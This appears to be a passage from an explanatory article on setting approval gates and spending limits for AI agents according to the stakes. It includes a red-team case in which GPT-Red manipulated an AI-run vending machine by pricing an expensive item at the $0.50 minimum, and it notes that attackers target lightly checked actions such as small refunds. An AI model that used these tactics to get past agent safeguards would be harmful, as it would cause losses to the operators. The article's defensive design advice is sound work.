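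A strict confirmation gate that users switch off protects them less than a looser one they leave on. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had run it in the mode that skips approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

However, the operator doesn't have to apply the same limit to every action. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each message when the agent comments on a colleague's work, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every call by hand when the agent works on live systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they aren't a representative sample, but even they block or review the actions that would be hardest to undo.

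The size of a limit, as well as where it applies, has to depend on the stakes. When OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office, GPT-Red cut the price of one item to the machine's $0.50 minimum and listed an expensive new item at the same price. Help Net Security's account suggests that the minimum held. It would have limited the loss on a bag of chips, but it did almost nothing to limit the loss on the expensive item. A minimum set at each item's cost would have prevented a loss on either.

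Setting limits according to the stakes also encourages anyone trying to manipulate the agent to target the actions with the fewest checks, such as refunds under $50. The shop can let the agent issue those refunds without review but cap their daily total, so honest customers face delays only after the cap is reached.
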